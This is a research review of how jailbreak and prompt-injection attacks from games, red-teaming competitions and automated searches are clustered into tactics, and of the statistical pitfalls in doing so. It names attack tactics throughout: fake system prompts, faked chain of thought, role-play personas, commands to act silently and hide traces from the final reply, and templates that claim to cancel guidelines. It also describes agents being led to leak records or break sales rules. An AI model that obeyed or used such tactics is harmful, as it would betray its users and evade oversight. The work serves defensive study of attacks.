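Hossain and colleagues produced a dataset well suited to testing whether extraction separates tactic from topic, although that was not their aim. They applied each of their 912 strategies to the same 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts, and sorted the requests into 14 types of cyberattack by a majority vote of six language models. The strategy and request behind every prompt are therefore known. An analyst could cluster the prompts directly, cluster extracted descriptions of them, and measure how closely each set of clusters matches the strategies and the requests.

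## Prompt-injection games and competitions

WildTeaming needed GPT-4 to remove the topic from each prompt, but a game can limit differences in topic by giving every player the same goal. If everyone is trying to get a password out of a model, the attacks all ask for nearly the same thing, so clustering should mostly group them by tactic.

Games and competitions also record whether each attack worked. In Gandalf, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and an attack succeeds if they get it. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 prompts from the game in *Gandalf the Red*. They prefer checking whether an attack succeeded to judging whether a prompt looks malicious, because a defence can stop obvious attacks and still let subtle ones through. Players see the model's reply after each try, so they often revise their last attempt. Where they can also see what worked for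 others, they copy it. Revising and copying both fill a collection with near-identical texts.

### Sixteen strategies from word counts

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) is a game in which each player protects a virtual bank account. The player writes instructions that tell a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time) to reply "access granted" only to a secret access code. Attackers see neither the instructions nor the code. They steal money by hijacking the model into giving that reply without the code, or by extracting the code and entering it. The first data release contained 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct.

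The team clustered 3,912 distinct attacks that had probably succeeded, of which 2,326 were extractions and 1,586 were hijackings. An attack counted as an extraction if the model printed the code or the attacker entered it immediately afterwards. The team kept only hijackings that had worked at least once and that players had tried on more than one account, so the hijacking set favours attacks that people reused.

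Players often combined strategies, so Toyer and colleagues chose LDA, which can assign several topics to one text. Ordinary word counts worked badly on attacks full of repeated symbols, and OpenAI's tokenizer (a program that splits text into pieces) led to clusters defined mostly by punctuation. They therefore trained a tokenizer on the attacks themselves. The settings allowed 100 topics, but the team ignored any with ten or fewer attacks, which is probably how they arrived at 41. They read ten random attacks from each topic, dropped the incoherent topics and merged similar ones. Sixteen strategies remained:

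| Strategy | What the attack does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Requests the instructions or the winning reply | 374 |
| Repeated characters | Opens with a long run of the same characters | 304 |
| Response prefix | Dictates how the reply begins, then asks for the instructions | 221 |
| End ambiguity | Implies that the preceding text was unclear or wrong | 193 |
| Update instructions | Adds, changes or cancels instructions | 161 |
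| Write code | Asks for code, pseudocode or a manual | 126 |
| Sentient door | Casts the model as a living door with a new access code | 109 |
| Rare token | Includes a token that confuses GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83 |
| Creative writing | Asks for a poem, rap or story containing the password | 52 |
| Access code placeholder | Enters a phrase that stands for the code | 51 |
| Execute code | Asks the model to run code that prints the winning reply | 35 |
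| Check understanding | Asks the model to explain its instructions | 31 |
| No spaces | Runs the words together | 29 |
| Few-shot | Gives examples of the model granting access | 26 |
| Roleplay | Casts the model as some other being that reveals the password | 22 |
| Binary | Encodes the text in binary | 22 |

All sixteen are tactics. Some of the variety may come from the rules, because high-ranked players who attacked low-ranked accounts had to obey restrictions such as writing without vowels.

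The counts add up to 1,839, so at least 53% of the attacks have no named strategy. One reason is that an attack counted towards a topic only if LDA gave that topic a probability of at least 0.5. An attack can't reach that threshold for two topics unless they tie exactly, and an attack that mixes three topics equally doesn't reach it for any of them. The threshold therefore removes much of the advantage for which the team chose LDA. Toyer and colleagues call the counts "very rough estimates" of how common each strategy was.

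They also plotted the weekly frequency of the eight largest topics over nine weeks. Most players began by asking directly. The sentient-door role-play then became popular, followed later by the rare token. This order is probably reliable, but the exact frequencies depend on the same rough classification.

### How copying makes dense clusters

Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. Toyer and colleagues expected them to use this record to fix their defences and to try the successful attacks on other players.

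*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often players reused attacks they had received, using all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. It compared the attacks each player had received with attacks that were circulating among similar accounts at the same time but never reached that player. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was 0.72% for ordinary failed attacks the player had received and 0.03% for attacks the player hadn't received. Private sharing between players is unlikely to explain this, because players almost never used the same attacker's other texts.

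Copying also helps explain the waves. An attack spreads from target to target until enough of them change their defences. After a player changed defences, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against others.

To find edited copies, Chen and colleagues broke each text into overlapping runs of five characters. They then compared the sets of runs, $A$ and $B$, by Jaccard similarity, the share of all the runs that occur in both texts:

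$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The researchers went through the texts in order of first appearance. Each text joined the family of the most similar earlier "founder" (the first text in a family) if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise founded a new family. The 271,378 distinct texts formed 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 members. A coder who didn't know the study's questions compared 130 pairs of texts, each pair from the same family, and judged every pair to be edited copies.

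Removing exact duplicates would leave all 1,667 members of the largest family in the data, and they would probably form one dense cluster. Such a cluster shows that an attack spread widely, not that many people thought of it independently.

Clustering only the successful attacks roughly doubles the share of texts that may be second-hand, from about a quarter to about half. In 74.5% of the attacks whose history Chen and colleagues traced, the attacker was the first known user of the text and had received no earlier variant of it, but those attacks produced only 48% of the successful hijackings.

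### Shared templates in the 2025 agent competition

Later competitions set many tasks instead of one, so their prompts again vary by topic. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants attacked AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. They either wrote to an agent directly or hid instructions in material that it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, with over 60,000 successes. Each of the 44 scenarios had a target behaviour, such as leaking a patient's records. Some prizes depended on the number of successes, so participants had a good reason to reuse a template that worked.

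The Gray Swan team looked for such templates among all the successful single-turn attacks. They embedded each prompt with all-mpnet-base-v2 and retrieved its 100 nearest neighbours. They linked two prompts only if the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 and targeted different behaviours. Each connected component (a set of prompts linked directly or through other prompts) became a cluster. The paper's plot shows the clusters that covered at least five behaviours and two models and had an average internal similarity above 0.9.

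Requiring linked prompts to target different behaviours is sensible, since otherwise hundreds of revisions of one attack on one agent could form the largest clusters. But combining that rule with a limit of 100 neighbours may hide some popular templates. If a template has several hundred close copies aimed at one behaviour, a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours may all be among those copies, and the prompt would then have no links to other behaviours.

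The team found that most attacks were tailored to one behaviour and model, but a significant subset worked more widely. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of behaviours against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B, both now old models. These clusters depend on shared wording, so they are narrower than tactics.

### A map of attack strategies

In a separate analysis, the same team used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen language model to embed whole traces of successful attacks, presumably including the agents' replies and actions. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP. For one behaviour, the purchase of a forbidden item, they applied DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN that looks for dense regions at one fixed density.

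The main text describes each sub-cluster as a unique strategy, but in the caption the clusters only "roughly correspond" to broader strategies. The caption's wording seems safer because the team didn't score the clusters against human labels. Looking for strategies within one behaviour makes sense because a trace contains a lot of text about its scenario, so a map of all traces probably separates scenarios first. Within one scenario the topic is fixed, as in Tensor Trust, so differences in tactic are easier to see.

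The paper names three common strategies. A system prompt override imitates the developer's instructions to add an exception to one rule or replace all of them. Faux reasoning imitates the model's private reasoning, as if the model had already approved the request. A new-session attack is written as if the conversation had restarted or its background data had changed. The paper doesn't report how many attacks used each strategy.

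### Twenty-seven strategies and five templates

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later Gray Swan competition in which participants could attack only by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. After removing exact repeats for the same model and scenario, the team had 271,588 chats from 464 participants, including 8,648 successful attacks. The competition has since become a series, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round, so changes in the clusters over time could reflect the tasks as much as the attackers.

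To find strategies, they had Gemini 3 Flash tag each submission with up to eight strategies and describe them, much as GPT-4 did for WildTeaming. They embedded more than 150,000 descriptions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters with k-means, which *LLMail-Inject* (2025) also applied to competition data. Gemini 3 Flash named each cluster from ten samples, Gemini 3 Pro condensed the list, and the team edited it down to 27 strategies. Unlike WildTeaming's developers, this team kept merging until the list was short enough for people to read, so the number of strategies partly reflects how much detail they chose to keep.

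The team then assigned the 27 strategies back to all the chats, about four to each. Here are the five most common, followed by the three with the highest success rates and the three with the lowest. The last column multiplies attempts by the published success rate:

| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue valid justification | 51% | 3.5% | 4,850 |
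| Command silent or hidden execution | 44% | 3.0% | 3,580 |
| Impersonate authority or user | 41% | 3.4% | 3,780 |
| Embed in legitimate context | 38% | 3.4% | 3,510 |
| Fake system prompt | 30% | 3.6% | 2,950 |
| Fake chain of thought | 5.1% | 4.3% | 600 |
| Request to disable critical thoughts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 550 |
| Offer reward and punishment | 2.4% | 4.0% | 260 |
| Redefine real words | 12.6% | 1.9% | 650 |
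| Multilingual text | 0.6% | 1.9% | 30 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.4% | 1.6% | 20 |

Damianakis and Psounis mapped all 27 onto their own taxonomy and classed nearly all of them as construction, so these are again tactics. But the competition's rules affected how common they were. Commands to act silently appear in 44% of attempts, very likely in part because of the concealment requirement.

The success rates are weaker evidence of each strategy's effectiveness than the ranking suggests. Twenty-four of the 27 rates lie between 3.0% and 4.3%, whereas the rates for target models range from 0.5% to 8.5%. A typical attempt used four strategies, so each strategy's rate also reflects the others used with it. Participants also chose their own targets, so a strategy could have a high success rate because people used it mostly on weak models.

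Dziemian and colleagues looked for templates separately, using successful attacks only. They again used all-mpnet-base-v2 and connected components, but with a threshold of 0.8, and kept clusters that covered at least three scenarios:

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 |
| Harmless opening followed by malicious commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 |
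| High-priority rules set off by lines and emojis | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 |
| Formal document that cancels the usual guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 |
| Invented "alignment modes" that reinterpret the rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 |

Four of the five clusters each came from one person, while nine people used the fifth, the harmless opening. The whole collection is similarly concentrated, with the 50 most active participants producing about 88% of the activity. The clusters are therefore poor evidence of what most attackers do, though they are good evidence that a template works across scenarios and models.

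### How links chain unlike prompts together

As in JailbreakHub's looser families, chains of links can put prompts with little in common into one cluster. With cosine similarity, one can calculate how far apart they can be. A similarity of $t$ corresponds to an angle of $\arccos t$ between two vectors, and in the worst case the angles along a path add up. As long as the total is no more than 180 degrees, the lowest possible similarity after $m$ links is

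$$\cos(m\arccos t)$$

At the 2025 competition's threshold of 0.9, the cosine similarity between the two ends of a chain can fall to 0.62 after two links and 0.22 after three. At the 2026 threshold of 0.8, it can fall to 0.28 after two links and below zero after three. Real embeddings rarely reach these minimums, but even a high link threshold doesn't guarantee similarity across a whole cluster.

Many such chains can form in competition data. A participant who rewrites one paragraph of a template at a time may end with a completely different text, even though each version is close to the one before. Combined attacks can also link dissimilar ones. For example, if one player uses a fake system prompt, another uses a threat and a third uses both, the third attack may link the other two.

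The 2025 team's filter on average similarity removes many of these chains, but it can miss a small group linked to a large one. Suppose a cluster has 50 copies of one template and 5 of another. Similarity is 0.98 between copies of the same template and averages 0.70 between copies of different templates, with one pair just close enough to link. The average over all 1,485 pairs is still about 0.93, so the mixed cluster passes. Reporting the lowest similarity in each cluster would reveal the problem.

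Chen and colleagues' method limits chaining differently, by requiring each text to resemble the founder and not just some other member. Jaccard distance, $1-J$, obeys the triangle inequality, so two texts that are each within 0.4 of the founder are at most 0.8 apart and have a similarity of at least 0.2. This limit is loose and only as reliable as the estimated similarities, but it doesn't weaken as the family grows.

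### What clustering only successes hides

Toyer and colleagues' LDA, both analyses of the 2025 competition and the 2026 template search left out failed attacks. This keeps the data manageable, but the size of a cluster then depends on how often people tried an attack as well as how often it worked. In the 2026 data, redefining words produced about 650 successes and fake chains of thought about 600. Someone who saw only the successes would consider them about equally dangerous, although fake chains of thought had more than twice the success rate.

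Successful attacks also come mostly from less robust models. Even though Dziemian and colleagues sampled at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, their benchmark of 2,679 attacks has 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition. The Opus attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The Opus attacks may be the most informative in the benchmark, but they make up less than 2% of it.

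A recorded success can also be a mistake by the judge. In the 2025 competition, one participant passed a test for French output by having the agent repeat a single word that French shares with English. Another got an agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal price by claiming it was ten times as concentrated, although the agent was supposed to break the rule knowingly. If other participants copy tricks like these, a dense cluster of recorded successes may mostly contain ways to fool the judge.

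Even a correctly judged success may depend on luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Some attacks recorded as failures might likewise have worked on a second try.

Finally, the successful text may be only the last step of an attack. Tensor Trust counts a reply that begins with "access granted" and then adds other words as a failure. Chen and colleagues found 9,621 cases in which an attacker received such a reply. In 58% of them, the attacker hijacked the account within an hour, almost always with a different text. Clustering only the successes would leave out the earlier attempts that may have shown the attacker what to change.

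## Attacks generated by automated search

The first work to cluster machine-written attacks left out failed attempts, as most of the competition analyses did. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write test questions and ran k-means on the ones that succeeded. Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, looked for vulnerable regions, areas of the embedding space where a model tends to give harmful answers. Finding these regions requires the failed attacks too, because ten successes are weak evidence of vulnerability in an area where another ninety attacks failed.

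### How AttaQ finds weak spots

The AttaQ dataset consists of questions that a model should decline to answer. Some are opening messages from Anthropic's crowdworker transcripts. A language model wrote the rest, starting either from a short list of harms or from 94 offences on Wikipedia's page about crime. Each question has one of seven labels, such as violence or deception.

The team asked five models every question, all of them now long outdated. A preference model scored each answer together with its question, and the team rescaled the scores from 0 (most harmful) to 1. They embedded only the questions, using the encoder gte-large, so refusals couldn't form their own cluster.

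Kour and colleagues compared four ways of finding vulnerable regions. Cluster-and-filter runs HDBSCAN on all the questions and keeps the clusters with low median scores, but it can miss a small group of harmful answers inside a large harmless cluster. Filter-and-cluster removes the failed attacks first, much as Perez and colleagues did, so it can flag an area as a weak spot even when most attacks there fail. Semantic-value fusion adds a tenth of two questions' scores to the cosine distance between them, which pushes questions with harmless answers away from all the others.

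The team's preferred method, homogeneity-preserving clustering, leaves the distances alone and restricts which groups may merge:

1. Every question starts as its own group.
2. The algorithm finds the two groups with the smallest average cosine distance between their questions.
3. It calculates how much a merger would add to the spread of scores. If the increase is below 0.01, it merges the groups. Otherwise it bars that pair and tries the next closest.
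4. It stops when no remaining pair is closer than 0.2, and treats groups of fewer than ten questions as outliers.

For groups $C_i$ and $C_j$, with $n_i$ and $n_j$ questions and average scores $\bar h_i$ and $\bar h_j$, the increase in spread is

$$\Delta=(n_i+n_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(C_i\cup C_j)-n_i\,\mathrm{Var}(C_i)-n_j\,\mathrm{Var}(C_j)=\frac{n_i n_j}{n_i+n_j}\,(\bar h_i-\bar h_j)^2$$

The right-hand form shows that Δ depends only on the groups' sizes and average scores. Suppose ten questions about shoplifting have an average score of 0.10, and ten about stealing from an employer average 0.30. Then Δ is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, which is twenty times the limit, so the groups don't merge, however similar their meaning. The rule also gets stricter as groups grow. Two single questions can merge if their scores differ by less than 0.14, but two groups of ten need averages within 0.045 of each other.

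### How good are the regions?

For each method, the team examined the five clusters with the lowest median scores. These are the ranges across the five models:

| Method | Median score | Spread of scores within clusters | Silhouette | ARI with the seven labels | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-and-filter | 0.31–0.74 | 0.08–0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 43 |
| Filter-and-cluster | 0.27–0.67 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.27–0.35 | 0.06–0.27 | 10–35 |
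| Semantic-value fusion | 0.09–0.79 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.04–0.22 | 7–35 |
| Homogeneity-preserving | 0.13–0.58 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.16–0.33 | 15–26 |

Homogeneity-preserving clustering found the most harmful regions for four of the five models. It also had the highest ARI for four of them, although Kour and colleagues write that it did for all five. They conclude that it beats the other methods on virtually every model.

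The comparison favours this method. Each merger adds less than 0.01 to the total squared deviation, so the standard deviation within a cluster can't exceed 0.1. The small spread is therefore largely guaranteed. The method also produces many more clusters than the others, so its five lowest medians would tend to be lower by chance alone.

The ARI is also not a fully independent check, because the seven labels came from a classifier that used the same gte-large embeddings the team later clustered, although people reviewed the labels with semi-automated tools. A high ARI may not be desirable here either, since Kour and colleagues argue that weak spots cross the boundaries of predefined categories.

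A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to write new questions for each region and see whether they also draw harmful answers. The paper does give a good reason to map each model separately. Harmfulness scores were only weakly correlated between models, at 0.26 or less, so a question's success against one model is weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

The region names also need checking. A language model titled each region from a deliberately varied sample of its questions. One region's title is a question about stealing without getting caught, but the region includes a request for pranks to play on a rival at work.

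### Query groups and tactic families

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* presents a system that combines harmful queries with tactics from WildTeaming's collection and learns which combinations work. The paper clusters successful queries and successful tactics separately, which keeps topic apart from tactic. This doesn't require the extraction step that WildTeaming needed, because the system already stores queries and tactics as separate texts.

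The results come from 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B in each of two settings. The exploratory setting covered a wide range of combinations, while the aggressive setting focused on those likely to succeed. The developers used HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15.

In the exploratory setting, the queries fell into 14 groups. The largest were mental health (23.6%), fraud and cybercrime (18.0%), medical misinformation (14.5%) and privacy violations (7.8%). The tactics fell into nine families. The most common were fictitious framing (30.8%), role-play (26.7%), obfuscation (22.3%) and legitimisation (9.3%), which gives the request a respectable purpose. Some of the names look doubtful. For instance, the example printed for "financial fraud" is a question about a named investor's holdings, which sounds more like a privacy violation.

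### Fourteen clusters for fourteen categories

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain and colleagues combined 912 strategies with 125 requests, but they clustered only the plain requests, so their clustering covers only topics. They embedded the requests with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ran k-means with 14 clusters to match their 14 cyberattack categories, and concluded that the result validated those categories.

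The published table of clusters and categories covers 114,912 prompts, and most of its large entries are at or just above a multiple of 912. Evidently each request appears about 912 times, once for every strategy. Identical texts have identical vectors, so k-means always puts them in the same cluster. Hossain and colleagues point to keylogging, password cracking and privilege escalation as categories concentrated in a single cluster. Keylogging has five distinct requests, so its concentration is some evidence of a real group. Password cracking and privilege escalation have only one request each, so k-means couldn't have split them.

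Dividing the entries by 912 and rounding gives exactly 125 requests, so the match between clusters and categories can be scored. Malware accounts for 71 of the requests and appears in 12 of the 14 clusters. Guessing the most common category in each request's cluster would be right 71% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing malware. The ARI is about 0.20. The clusters carry some information about the categories, particularly social engineering, which has eight of its eleven requests in one cluster, but the match is weak support for a claim of validation.

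Having as many clusters as categories is not evidence for the categories, because k-means set to 14 clusters returns 14 for any data. One category, fileless attacks, contains none of the 125 requests, and three clusters contain only malware requests. One could test the categories by choosing the number of clusters without reference to them, or by checking whether they fit the clusters better than another set of categories does.

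The category labels are also uncertain. In an audit of 300 prompts, the majority vote of six language models matched 71.1% of the labels on which two human experts agreed. For USB-based attacks, the experts agreed 97.2% of the time, but their shared label never matched the models' label. That category has only two distinct requests, so one or two mistakes, copied hundreds of times, could explain the whole discrepancy.

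### Scam conversations in two languages

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, one language model plays a scammer and another plays the target. The study covers 18,648 dialogues in English and Chinese, spread evenly over ten types of fraud. The researchers ran BERTopic separately for each speaker and language. They then assigned the topics by hand to ten attacker families and ten defender families, with good agreement between the two people who did this (kappa 0.77). A topic could belong to several families. These are some of the results:

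| Family | Speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target to a private channel | Scammer | 84% | 81% |
| Display false credentials | Scammer | 84% | 78% |
| Create urgency | Scammer | 78% | 51% |
| Build rapport | Scammer | 20% | 17% |
| Stay on trusted channels | Target | 71% | 95% |
| Doubt the credentials | Target | 74% | 78% |
| Delay the decision | Target | 54% | 38% |
| Be ready to leave | Target | 2% | 0% |

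All the scammer families are tactics, but the percentages don't measure how often scammers used them, because each dialogue gets one topic per speaker and counts towards every family attached to that topic. The English scammer percentages add up to 506%, so the average dialogue counts towards about five of the ten families. The 0% in the last row means only that no Chinese topic received that label, so some targets may still have been ready to leave.

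This makes the differences between languages hard to interpret. Each language has its own topics, and the minimum cluster size was 25 for Chinese, slightly larger than for English. Attaching urgency to one large English topic but not to its Chinese counterpart could alone account for much of the gap. The paper gives neither the number of topics nor their sizes, so readers can't check whether this happened.

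The study also estimates how likely each defence is to follow each tactic on the next turn. But a topic that covers a speaker's whole side of a dialogue can't show which tactic the scammer used on a particular turn, so the estimates may mostly reflect which topics occurred in the same dialogue.

### Getting back what went in

The scammer families also resemble the scammers' instructions. The sample instructions in the paper describe someone who claims to have the target's order details (false credentials), moves the conversation to another messaging service (private channels), asks for verification codes (information harvesting) and warns about deadlines (urgency). These are four of the ten families. Finding them in the dialogues shows that the models followed instructions, but doesn't show that they would choose these tactics on their own.

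The targets' instructions were much less detailed. The sample describes an ordinary online shopper asking about the status of an order. Nobody told the model to delay or to doubt credentials, so the families for those behaviors are better evidence of how models behave. The family for withholding personal data is an exception, because the instructions prohibited real sensitive information.

Adaptive Instruction Composition has an even tighter link between input and output. Every text in its clusters came from a fixed pool of 50,500 queries and 13,311 tactics that WildTeaming's developers had released. The system's own wording appears only in the finished attacks, which its developers didn't cluster. They note that their groups reflect WildTeaming's categories, which is almost unavoidable given the source of the texts.

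The clusters could show where the target model is weak, but only if the make-up of the query pool is known. If 5% of the available queries concern mental health, a 23.6% share of the successes points to a real weakness, but if 20% do, random selection would give nearly the same result. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* reports success rates but no clusters for random selection, so this comparison is missing.

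A map of the AttaQ questions shows the same effect. The questions that a model wrote from a list of harms form tight clumps, which Kour and colleagues attribute to how they were made, while the questions from human red-teamers are more scattered.

Starting a search from known tactics helps it find attacks that work, but a cluster that matches one of those tactics isn't a discovery. The program can record which seed it used for each attack, so an analyst can calculate the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between clusters and seeds. If the AMI is close to 1, the clusters have only recovered the seeds. If it is low, the clusters that combine many seeds are worth reading first, because they may reflect something the search added, though they may also just reflect a change of topic.

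The encoder can also make the analysis circular. If a search is rewarded whenever a new attack lands far from its earlier ones in an embedding space, it can score well by changing the subject or the language while using the same trick every time. Clustered with the same encoder, the attacks will appear to form many well-separated groups, because the search was optimised for almost exactly that. Using a different encoder is a partial check, because it may also separate attacks by topic more than by tactic. Having people name the tactics in a random sample is slower but more convincing.

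Adaptive Instruction Composition is a milder case because it doesn't reward distance directly. It predicts success from sentence embeddings compressed to ten dimensions with UMAP, and it sometimes tries combinations because its predictions for that part of the space are uncertain. The paper also measures diversity by embedding similarity. If the same encoder was used for both, the search and the measurement would both miss differences between attacks that the encoder doesn't capture.

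### Why more clusters needn't mean more variety

Developers often want to show that their system produces varied attacks, and a count of clusters is an easy number to report. The two settings of *Adaptive Instruction Composition* show how it can mislead:

| | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successes | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Groups of successful queries | 14 | 24 |
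| Distinct queries among the successes | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of successful queries | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Distinct queries in each 300 successes | 284–294 | 231–247 |

The aggressive setting has ten more groups, but its queries are less varied on every other measure. Its developers attribute the extra groups to the larger number of successes and describe them as narrower and more focused on health.

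This can happen because a cluster needs at least 15 texts, which is 1% of the 1,552 successes in the exploratory setting but only 0.3% of the 4,500 in the aggressive one. A theme that makes up 0.5% of the successes in each setting would have about 8 texts in the exploratory setting, too few to form a cluster, and about 22 in the aggressive one.

Repeated queries may have added more groups. The system never reuses a successful combination of query and tactic, but it can pair a successful query with a new tactic. In the aggressive setting, each successful query worked about 4.3 times on average. If the developers left these repeats in the data, as their explanation suggests, one query that worked with fifteen tactics would be enough to form a group.

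A count also treats a cluster with 30% of the texts the same as one with 1%. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and a common solution is the effective number of clusters,

$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of texts in cluster $c$. The sum is the chance that two random texts share a cluster, as in the comparison of STAR with other sources, and $D$ is the number of equal-sized clusters that would give the same chance. For the nine tactic families, the four published shares put $D$ at about 4, whatever the sizes of the other five. For the 14 query groups it is between 7 and 8, provided that HDBSCAN left no texts out as noise.

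A fair comparison of two attack generators needs the same target model, judge of success and starting material, since a system given 13,000 tactics should produce more variety than one given ten. The analyst would then remove repeats, draw equal numbers of successful attacks from each system and cluster them together, so that the same cluster boundaries apply to both. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the result depends on which attacks were drawn.

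Equal numbers of successes are the right basis for comparing how varied a typical batch of attacks is, and equal numbers of attempts for comparing how much variety a fixed amount of searching produces. The exploratory setting produces more varied queries on either basis. At equal attempts, however, the aggressive setting's successes contain 2,933 distinct tactics, compared with 1,414 for the exploratory setting. The aggressive setting also repeats few tactics. Against another model, Mistral-7B, it used about 480 distinct tactics in every 500 successes, compared with about 500 for random choice. So it narrowed its topics but hardly narrowed its tactics, which the count of 24 query groups doesn't measure.

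## How the choice of embedding model changes the clusters

Most of the clusterings described so far used a single encoder, usually all-mpnet-base-v2 or a version of MiniLM, so it is hard to tell which attack families would still form clusters with a different one. To test this, Damianakis and Psounis encoded the same prompt injections in three ways, clustered each set of vectors with the same methods, and compared the clusters with labels for how each attack works.

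### One set of templates, three encodings

The data are 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test of attacks on AI agents, supplies 2,000 of them, or 43%. Damianakis and Psounis replaced every payload with a placeholder because the same request often occurs in several templates. ASB, for example, puts each of its 400 requests into five different wrappers. With the payloads left in, an encoder sensitive to meaning could group the five versions of a request instead of the 400 uses of a wrapper. Even with the placeholder, ASB's templates still name a tool, and each tool name goes with only one request.

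The labels describe tactics, using a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It has six classes: manipulating the instruction itself, imitating a trusted source, obfuscation, social engineering, inventing a scenario, and dictating the form of the reply. These divide into 34 techniques, of which 33 occur in the templates. A language model tagged each template with every technique it found, and each distinct combination of classes and techniques counts as a category. This produces 631 categories with about seven templates each. The standard is strict, because two templates that share four of their five techniques are treated as just as different as two that share none.

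The two encoders, F2LLM-v2-14B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are large language models retrained to produce vectors. The researchers ran both without an instruction, then ran F2LLM again with one sentence attached to every template: "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task."

The instruction can change a text's embedding because the encoder reads the two as one sequence and uses its internal state at the end of that sequence as the embedding. The encoder learns to take the instruction into account during training. *F2LLM-v2* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage in which examples carry an instruction for their task. A clustering example consists of two texts from one class and a third from another, and the model learns to place the first two closer together. A class may be a subject in one dataset and a sentiment in another, so the instruction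 helps the model determine which kind of similarity matters. None of the task types in the training data is about rhetoric, though, so an instruction about rhetorical strategy depends on the model's ability to generalise.

Adding an instruction sentence probably wouldn't help much with an older encoder such as all-mpnet-base-v2. *Answer is All You Need* (2024) points out that generic embeddings represent overall similarity and don't follow instructions. The paper instead proposes treating the instruction as a question about the text and encoding the expected answer. Clio does something similar with written answers.

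### What the instruction changed

These are the results for k-means with 33 clusters, one for each technique in the labels. The last column shows how well the labels match a simple sorting of the templates by benchmark:

| | F2LLM, plain | F2LLM, instructed | Qwen3, plain | Sorted by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, single run | 0.137 | 0.387 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| AMI, single run | 0.363 | 0.514 | 0.261 | 0.40 |
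| AMI, average of five seeds | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| AMI without ASB, average of five seeds | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Adding the instruction raised AMI by 0.15 without any change to the model. F2LLM evidently encodes a good deal about tactics, but without the instruction, other features have more influence on the distances between embeddings.

Most of this gain depends on ASB. When Damianakis and Psounis scored only the other 2,663 templates, the benefit of the instruction fell from 0.17 to 0.04 (comparing five-seed averages). ASB's five wrappers occur 400 times each with little variation, so an encoding that separates them gets a large part of the collection right. Recognising a technique in many different wordings is harder, and the instruction helped much less with that. The three encodings ranked in the same order without ASB, but the gain from instructing an encoder on a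 more varied collection would probably be closer to 0.04.

On the full data, sorting the templates by source benchmark, which needs no encoder, matched the labels better than either plain encoding did. Benchmarks tend to reuse their own techniques, so you can already tell a lot about how a template works from its source. Only the instructed encoding beat the sorting on the full data, by 0.11 in AMI. Without ASB, that lead shrank to 0.05, and plain F2LLM also beat the sorting, but by only 0.01.

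Damianakis and Psounis summarise their finding as "Steering, not scale, recovers construction." Their evidence for steering (using an instruction) is good, because the two F2LLM runs differ only in whether they use one. However, they report only one instruction, so the gain could come from the words "rhetorical strategy" or from having any instruction. Testing an instruction to represent the topic, or one irrelevant to the task, would help show which.

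The claim that model size matters little is harder to support with this experiment. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has the lowest score, but it is both the smaller model and from a different developer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. Running several sizes of F2LLM on the same templates would test the claim more directly. Size does seem to matter little on ordinary text. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) measured how well clusters matched known categories on nine datasets, and the average rose only from 62.9 to 66.5 out of 100 between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of F2LLM. This makes the claim plausible for attacks too, but the result is about grouping text by subject, not by attack tactic.

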